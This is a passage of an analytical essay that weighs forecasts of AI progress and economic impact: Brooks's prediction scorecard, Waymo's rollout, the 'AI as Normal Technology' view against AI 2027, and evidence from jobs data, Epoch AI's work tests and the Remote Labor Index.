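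Brooks also complained of "exponentialism", the belief that a quantity which has been doubling will go on doing so. Between 2003 and 2007, the music storage on a $400 iPod doubled every year, from 10 gigabytes to 160. Ten more doublings would have given

160 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 164,000 gigabytes

by 2017, but the best iPod that year held 128. Growth had stopped because 160 gigabytes was already enough for almost anyone's music. An exponential trend can also end at a physical limit, or may never have been exponential at all. Brooks put AI in this last group, since the success of deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) had taken thirty years and nobody had seen it coming. That was reasonable in 2017, when nobody had a long series of measurements of general AI ability. METR and Epoch AI have since measured several years of rapid growth, though the iPod is a reminder that a perfect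 fit to past data can't show when growth will stop.

A third mistake is to imagine a technology so advanced that nobody knows its limits. Brooks pictures Isaac Newton with an iPhone. Newton might wonder whether it could turn lead into gold, and he wouldn't guess that it needed charging. Brooks says that people who debate AGI with him often reply that he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, which isn't an argument. This is a fair objection to any story in which a superintelligence can do whatever the plot requires. But the same ignorance can make people expect too little, just as Newton wouldn't have guessed that the phone could reach someone in another country. In the same essay, Brooks wrote that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into their first programming course. He took this as a sign that AI was a long way from improving itself, but nine years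 later AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

The last of the four is to underestimate how long deployment takes. Brooks had seen factories still running Windows 3.0, released in 1990, because it worked and nobody wanted to touch it. In 1987, Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself 20 kilometres along a public motorway. Brooks thought real deployment of driverless cars might come four to six decades later, or between 2027 and 2047.

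### Dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a long list of dated predictions about driverless cars, robots and AI, and space travel. He promised to review them every January until 2050, just after his 95th birthday. He dated most of them "no earlier than" a certain year, a few "by" a certain year, and some "not in my lifetime", meaning not before 2050.

Brooks chose the dates by asking how far each technology had come. He thought that if companies had deployed something at scale and only needed to improve it, it might spread fairly soon. If it existed only as a prototype, it was a long way off, and if nobody had shown it working in a laboratory, it was much further off.

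A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the date. If Brooks says 2028 and the event happens in 2060, he still counts as right, so a very pessimistic forecaster would get a perfect score. Only one of his 18 predictions about cars gives a year by which the event should have happened. It says a major city will ban human drivers from a substantial area between 2027 and 2031. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), Brooks says no city, except perhaps Singapore, has given this any thought, and that the 2031 date is in grave danger.

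His high score is therefore better evidence that other people promised too much than that he can predict when things will happen. He does deserve credit for seeing that the promises were extravagant. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, he lists 20 predictions about driverless cars that were circulating among executives in 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and by his count none of those had come true.

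### Six predictions marked

The marks in this table are stricter than Brooks's own in some places and more generous in others.

| Prediction | Date given in 2018 | Record to late 2026 | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major American city, with pick-up and drop-off anywhere in their area | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo had a very similar service in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Wrong |
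| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo was aiming for ten cities by the end of 2026 | Almost certainly right |
| Laboratory demonstration of a robot that carries a parcel from a van to inside the front door | No earlier than 2025 | Nobody has given a convincing one | Right |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | Laboratories have shown only attempts at single tasks | Almost certainly right |
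| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning, based on work already published | 2023 to 2027 | Language models took over in 2023 | Partly right |
| Conversational agents in general use that keep track of long-term context and don't repeat themselves | 2025 | Chatbots are fluent, but Brooks thinks they still lack a proper memory | Too early, by his own marking |

Brooks concedes that Waymo's service in San Francisco "looks and feels like" the one he had expected to arrive eight years later. He classes it as "hemming and hawing", a category he added in 2025 for achievements that resemble a prediction but don't work as people had expected. Waymo's cars still depend on people. For example, remote staff can tell a car to ignore a dead traffic light, and gig workers earn about $20 to shut a door a passenger has left open.

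This help adds to Waymo's costs, but passengers still ride without a driver. Brooks counted services with remote operators when he marked the 50-city prediction, and by that standard the 2032 prediction has failed. He has a better defence in his original post, which said his milestones were about viable businesses and not demonstrations. Waymo's revenue was running at about $350 million a year in January, but that figure doesn't show whether the company makes a profit.

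Brooks counts language models as a success for his prediction because the paper that introduced their basic design had appeared six months earlier, in June 2017. He admits that he had no idea they would be the next big thing. It is also doubtful that they went beyond deep learning, since he says they use the same kind of network with many more layers.

Brooks made his most important forecast for AGI outside his tables. In 2018 he wrote that AI would consist of "point solutions for a long, long time to come", and that researchers were less than 1% of the way to human-level intelligence and physical ability, though he admitted to making up the percentage. A single model can now write software, translate and prove theorems, so it is not a point solution. Brooks did not foresee this change even when it was close. In January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he thought progress would be even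 slower than he had expected five years before, according to Slashdot's *Rodney Brooks Reviews 5-Year-Old Predictions* (2023).

Brooks has been much better at forecasting machines that have to handle objects. In 2025 he predicted that robots in general use would still have "pathetic" dexterity compared with human hands beyond 2036. If he is right, high-level machine intelligence, which covers every task, can't arrive by 2036, however good language models become.

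### Waymo in late 2026

Driverless taxis are a useful test of forecasts of slow change because the technology works and its spread is easy to measure. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, provides more than half a million rides a week. Its cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver by June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports Waymo's finding that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

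The fleet is still tiny. Brooks cites estimates for August 2025 that add up to about 1,800 cars in five cities. He notes in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that Waymo had a licence for about 4,000 in San Francisco a year later. That was 39 years after Dickmanns's drive, so Brooks's range of four to six decades looks reasonable, if slightly late at its early end.

Growth has also brought new problems. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for confirmation faster than remote staff could answer them, and stationary cars blocked junctions. In May 2026 the company withdrew from freeways after several safety incidents. It later returned, but on 11 November California barred its cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get round highway patrol cars that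 were holding back traffic. Waymo said that nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country.

One regulator's order stopped part of a service that had a better average safety record than human drivers. The order may still have been reasonable, because a low crash rate on city streets doesn't show that the cars are safe around road crews on freeways. It is a clear example of how institutions, and not just technology, determine how fast AI spreads.

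### Invention, application and adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI in general will spread this way. *AI as Normal Technology*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, argues that AI is a tool people can keep under control, and that it will change society at roughly the speed of earlier inventions. They regard electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant.

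"AI as Normal Technology" separates three processes that people often treat as one. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns these methods into products, such as a program that helps people write code. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and firms may then take years to reorganise their work around it. Different factors limit the speed of each process, so a sudden improvement in models needn't cause a sudden change in the economy.

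The main historical comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* is with electricity. Factories got their first electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity did not rise much until the 1920s. At first, owners replaced one large steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole building.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI's transformative economic effects will take decades. They expect people and organisations to stay in control, and more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI. They reject the idea of a "fast takeoff", in which AI rapidly improves itself, and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. They call this their median outcome but give no probabilities.

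Brooks gives similar figures from his own reading of history. He says software typically takes 20 years or more to reach full scale, and technologies that reshaped the world economy needed more than 50 years of continuous large-scale use to do so. When a reader asked whether these cycles were getting shorter, he replied that people always think their own time is different, which doesn't answer the question. More than a billion people were using chatbots within four years of ChatGPT's launch, much faster adoption than Brooks's figures would suggest, even if businesses take longer to reorganise.

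### The assumption that institutions will set the pace

Historians have measured how slowly electricity and other technologies spread. Narayanan and Kapoor can base a forecast about AI on this evidence only by assuming that institutions will continue to determine how fast technologies spread, however capable AI becomes.

This is plausible for hospitals, courts and power stations, where mistakes can do serious harm and the law requires approval. It is less certain elsewhere. An AI system can help a company plan its own reorganisation, whereas an electric motor couldn't design the new factory. New companies can also build their work around AI from the start and take customers from older ones that don't change. In both cases, how fast companies adopt AI would depend partly on how good it is, so past technologies would be a poor guide.

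The AI Futures Project, the team behind AI 2027, makes the strongest version of this objection in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. It predicts that AI will begin to improve itself in a loop within two to ten years, and thinks the resulting models will be so capable that any calculation about what AI can't do will be irrelevant. This is also a linking assumption that nobody has measured, and Brooks's complaint about magic applies to it unless the team can explain how such a model would speed up a clinical trial or a planning inquiry.

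Narayanan and Kapoor's view is hard to test with new models. In September 2025, on their website AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that people had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 was disappointing. Their argument had never depended on any one model. This is consistent, but it also means that an impressive model can't be strong evidence against their view.

### The statement of November 2026

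On 10 November 2026, the same day as the AI 2027 team's latest update, Narayanan and Kapoor published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). In it, they announced a research organisation to study what holds back AI's effects on society.

They still think that human and organisational change will limit the speed of transformation more than AI's abilities will, but they now put much more emphasis on how large the transformation could be. In 2025, they argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies, and in 2026 they wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". These claims are consistent, because controlling AI and adapting to it are different problems, but the later message is more urgent.

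Kapoor and colleagues have also changed how they treat self-improvement. In the 2025 essay, they rejected a fast takeoff and saw no need to look beyond the world it described. They now say they take AI's automation of AI research seriously, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, and plan to regularly measure progress towards self-improvement.

Kapoor and his co-authors doubt a takeoff mainly because of what they call a "growing chasm" between tasks with answers that are easy to check and open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. Their position is now easier to test than it was in 2025, because they would lose one of their best arguments if reviewers started accepting such papers.

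"AI as Normal Technology" also criticises people who want to keep existing institutions as they are, giving the example of resistance to driverless cars that are safer than human drivers. In response to the claim that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, it asks how trials could become faster. This is sensible advice, but it makes the forecast less definite, because if governments remove the obstacles, AI could change the economy sooner than the historical comparison suggests.

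### Output and jobs

So far, the economic figures look much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The economist Jason Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building data centres has raised American GDP by about 0.3%. Much of the money went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to domestic output. The stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6%. These gains come from building and financing AI, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity from using it "debatable and not large".

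HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026) put American unemployment at 4.0% in November 2026, and that rate is low by historical standards. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had blamed on AI since May 2023, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total over three and a half years is roughly 0.1% of the workforce. Goldman also estimates that construction employment connected with data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend.

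These numbers are strong evidence that AI hasn't yet caused mass unemployment, but they could fail to show an early effect. Companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or replace people with AI without saying so. Firms can also stop hiring junior staff without laying anyone off, and hiring had stalled by November. Goldman does see AI holding down employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

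Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) offers one explanation for the small effects. Its researchers gave six recent models tasks from their own jobs and graded the results by hand. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% of that standard and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch AI's index of benchmark results. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to identify the most important findings.

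Epoch AI is a small research group with demanding standards, so its tasks aren't typical of office work. The result supports Brooks's warning about performance and competence, because two models with nearly the same benchmark scores were 17 points apart on real tasks. It less strongly supports the idea that institutions determine how quickly AI is adopted. Epoch AI is keen to use AI and has few rules to slow it down, so the quality of the models' work was the limit.

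### Freelance projects

The best evidence against a slow forecast comes from the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025 in a paper of that name. They gave AI agents real projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, and counted how often the result was at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%.

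The number of doublings is

log₂(41.3 / 2.5) ≈ 4.0,

or one about every three months. Anthropic's table gives about 21% for two other leading models, which is still three doublings in just over a year.

The rise in AI's score on the index is some evidence against the idea of a growing chasm. The index uses freelance projects, which are much less tidy than coding tests and which no program can mark as right or wrong. If AI were improving quickly only at work that a computer can check, its score should have stayed low.

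The results of the index and Epoch AI's test seem to conflict, but freelancers and employees do different kinds of work. A freelancer works from a complete brief and delivers one finished product, while an employee has to know what colleagues tried last year and which question is worth asking. On one of Epoch AI's tasks, the analysis of a data centre, two Claude models reached the level of a contractor, which fits METR's earlier comparison of agents with contractors. AI may therefore affect freelance work well before it can replace many permanent staff.

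Even at a score of 41.3%, nearly three projects in five fall below the professional's standard. A client who can't tell which projects fall short still has to pay somebody to check them. The index measures what AI can do, not how many clients have stopped hiring freelancers.

### Fast capability with slow effects

Much of the dispute arises because the AI 2027 team mainly forecasts what AI will be able to do, while Narayanan and Kapoor mainly forecast its economic effect. Both forecasts could therefore be right for some years.

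A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how. Suppose AI can do 20% of the work in an economy, firms have handed over a tenth of that work, and each task they hand over costs half as much as before. The total saving is

0.20 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 1%

of the cost of all work. Spread over three years, this would be very hard to see among the ordinary ups and downs of the economy. If AI's abilities double and firms still hand over only a tenth of what it can do, the saving rises to 2%. If AI doesn't improve at all but firms hand over everything it can already do, the saving rises to 10%. An economist who sees only the 1% can't tell whether AI is weak or firms are slow.

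Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen of the AI 2027 team. They agreed that AI would behave like a normal tool until strong AGI arrived. They also expected AI to reach top scores on existing benchmarks by about 2028 but to keep failing at some routine real-world tasks until at least 2029. The AI 2027 team would probably no longer agree that these failures will last that long, given its November forecast for white-collar work.

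Small economic effects in 2026 therefore do little to decide between the camps, because both expected them. So does rapid progress on benchmarks.

### What would separate the two camps

The most informative evidence will come after AI can do nearly all the office work that people do. A reasonable sign of this would be AI matching professionals on at least 90% of the freelance projects and meeting Epoch AI's staff standard on most of its tasks. Economists could then watch productivity, the value that workers produce per hour, which grew by close to 3% a year in the United States during the computer boom around 2000. If growth stayed near or below that rate for five years after AI passed the threshold, Narayanan and Kapoor would have been right that institutions slow AI's effects. If it rose to 10% a year within two or three years, they would have been wrong, and AI 2027 would have been right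 that very capable AI overcomes such limits.

AI research offers an earlier test. Kapoor and his co-authors plan to repeat their experiment with better models. If expert reviewers begin to accept the agents' papers and laboratories still don't speed up much, something other than AI's ability must be limiting them. If the laboratories speed up sharply, the case for a fast takeoff becomes much stronger, even before any effect appears in the national figures.

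A deliberate slowdown, such as a government pause, would complicate both tests. A pause would leave the AI 2027 team's forecast untested, but Narayanan and Kapoor could count it as a success for theirs, because they expect governments, among other institutions, to set the pace. A fair comparison would require recording in advance which delays count as part of ordinary adoption and which count as a decision to stop.
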